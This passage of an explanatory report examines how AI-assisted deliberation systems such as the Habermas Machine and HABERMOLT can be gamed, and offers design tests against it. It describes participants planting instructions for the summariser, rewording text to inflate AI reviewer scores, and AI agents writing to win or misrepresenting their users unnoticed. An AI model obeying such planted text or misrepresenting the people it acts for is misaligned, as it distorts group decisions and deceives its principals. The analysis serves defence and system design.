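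The vote therefore removes most of the benefit of misreporting in this example, but only because at least one draft is still close to what the majority wants. A designer could protect the group further by drafting statements from each member's opinion separately, or by always including a draft from an earlier round.

Critiques may give people another reason to misreport. The Habermas Machine weighted majority and minority views roughly in proportion after the first round, but gave minorities extra weight after receiving critiques. If participants noticed this, some members of the majority might write critiques as though they belonged to the minority. Tessler and colleagues did not test this, but they state that the system assumes sincere opinions, that its complexity makes the effects of strategic behaviour hard to predict, and that people might learn to manipulate it through repeated use.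 They call for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to manipulate the system.

Wording alone may also affect the group statement. In an experiment with AI reviewers of scientific papers, Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, found that rewriting only the abstract, without changing the science, raised the average score by 1.31 points out of 10 with one reviewing model and 0.88 with another. The rewriting took about five minutes and cost about $1 per paper. The result may not carry over to a model that predicts how people would rank statements, which is a different task from reviewing, but a designer could easily test whether rewording an opinion changes the group statement.

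Participants can also submit text meant to instruct the summariser. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studies these attacks and defences against them.

### AI representatives

HABERMOLT is a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of absent users. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views, and then writes opinions, proposes group statements and ranks the proposals. The site uses the Schulze method to combine the rankings. It had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions when Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) analysed it in *HABERMOLT*.

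They worried that agents that both write and rank statements would write to win instead of to represent the group. In ten deliberations, they compared the site's method with nine others, including several in which the system wrote the statements and the agents only ranked them. Two language models acting as judges rated the site's method the most representative. But this is weak evidence about how the method handles strategic users, because the experiment did not include people who told their agents to misstate their views. Users can also connect agents they run themselves, with any instructions they like.

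The site's rule for new statements may let agents gain by misreporting their preferences. When an agent adds a statement, the site places it in the middle of every other agent's ranking until those agents next update their rankings. Suppose five agents have ranked statements A to D, and the fifth agent then adds X.

| Agent | Ranking after X arrives |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, X, C, D |
| 2 | B, A, X, D, C |
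| 3 | C, D, X, A, B |
| 4 | D, C, X, B, A |
| 5 (added X) | X, A, B, C, D |

X beats every other statement by three votes to two, although no other agent has judged it. The other agents can correct this at their next update, but the person who started the deliberation can close it before then. Requiring every agent to rank a new statement before it can win would prevent this.

Users may not notice when their agent misrepresents them. Only 8 of 91 users had ever revised an opinion their agent submitted. Opinions agents wrote without a new interview were more alike than those that followed an interview on the topic, and in one deliberation 36 of 54 began with the same phrase. This similarity could make a coordinated campaign harder to spot, since near-identical opinions may only reflect how language models write.

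*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) finds that critics of the Habermas Machine commonly argue that people should be able to trace and contest how a system represents them, not just endorse the result. A record that made this possible would help honest participants correct mistakes. Strategic participants could also use it to learn which wording had worked, so a designer may want to release it only after the decision.

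### Checks for an open system

A designer can examine an open system by asking four questions and running a test for each.

| Question | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report? | Compare volunteers with a random sample of people invited to take part | The two groups want clearly different things |
| How does the system verify identity? | Count the extra accounts needed to change a result, and price them | The accounts cost less than the change is worth |
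| Who picks the questions? | Recalculate the result using only questions that the operator chose | The result changes substantially |
| Who may add options? | Remove each option in turn, then add copies of it | The remaining options change places |

The first test needs a fairly large sample. If about half of people support a proposal, a random sample of 30 will usually come within 18 percentage points of the true share, and a sample of 400 within 5. A difference between the random sample and the volunteers does not prove manipulation, because volunteers often care more about the subject. The designer has to decide beforehand whether the system should serve everyone affected or mainly those who care enough to take part.

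Small groups are especially vulnerable to fake accounts. In the five-person Borda vote, Ana needed two extra accounts to make her favourite win, which would cost her $6 at X's price of $3 per verified phone number. Stricter checks raise the price but exclude some honest people, such as those without a suitable phone contract, and may discourage others from giving sensitive opinions. For a group of known members, such as the staff of a clinic, giving each person a single-use invitation is simpler and safer. Identity checks don't stop real people from coordinating, so a designer still has to run the coalition test.

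When participants choose the questions, the operator can set the weight of each subject before collecting any reports. Many prompts on one subject would then make the estimate for that subject more precise without increasing its share of the result.

Open nominations are harder to restrict, because participants sometimes propose a compromise the designer had not considered. The operator can merge near-duplicates before the vote and stop accepting new options early enough for everyone to judge them. It should also keep using the removal test after launch, because in Fleisig and colleagues' data, even an option added in good faith can change the order of the others.
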